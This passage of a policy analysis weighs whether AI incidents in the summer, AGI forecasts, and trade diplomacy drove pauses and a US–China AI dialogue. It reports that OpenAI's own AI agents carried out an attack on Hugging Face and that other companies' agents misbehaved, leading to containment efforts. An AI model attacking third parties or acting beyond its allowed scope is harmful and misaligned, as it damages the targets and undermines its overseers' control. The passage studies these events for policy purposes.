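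These decisions are hard to attribute to shorter timelines, because the forecasts moved in different directions and the leaders have not said which they believe. The attack on Hugging Face made advanced AI look more dangerous, but it also showed that AI agents could organise a complex operation, which might lead people to expect AGI sooner. In the RAND model, greater danger favours restraint, while a shorter wait for AGI weakens the threat of retaliation and can make restraint easier or harder in other ways. A government that changed its policy after the attack might have been responding to the danger or to the prospect of earlier AGI.

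The danger from OpenAI's existing systems explains its pause in training in August better than any change in the expected date of AGI does. Kokotajlo had brought his forecast forward in April, three months before the attack. OpenAI paused after it found that its own agents were responsible for the attack, and it wanted to contain systems it already had. Amodei's call in September is harder to interpret, because he was worried both about AI that could soon improve itself and about losing control of it.

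Trump, Amodei and the Chinese advisers all knew about the summer's incidents, but they drew different conclusions. The panellists in Hong Kong reportedly agreed that companies were already dealing with AI that helps to build its successors, yet most of them opposed a general slowdown. So believing that powerful AI is close doesn't by itself lead people to hold back. The companies whose agents had misbehaved slowed down the most. They had the most direct experience of the danger, but also the most to lose from lawsuits and new regulation, and either or both could explain this.

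The companies' restraint was small enough to fit Amodei's rule that a leader can slow down by no more than its lead. OpenAI paused for two weeks, about a fifteenth of the seven months by which American models lead Chinese ones on average. The pattern also resembles the outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader pauses and the laggard carries on. However, the players in that model are states, and the American government did not pause.

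Trump's remarks at the Shenzhen summit suggest why the incidents had less effect on his policy. He said AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. In the RAND model, both states race if either sees little danger. The incidents might have led to more restraint if both governments had treated them as evidence about their own systems instead of as a problem for a few American companies.

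The September agreement may also have had little to do with beliefs about AI. Officials prepared the dialogue through the same channel as the trade talks, under the same two negotiators, and both leaders wanted a successful summit. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, before any of the incidents. The summer's events probably made a communication channel more urgent, but better trade relations might have led to some kind of dialogue anyway.
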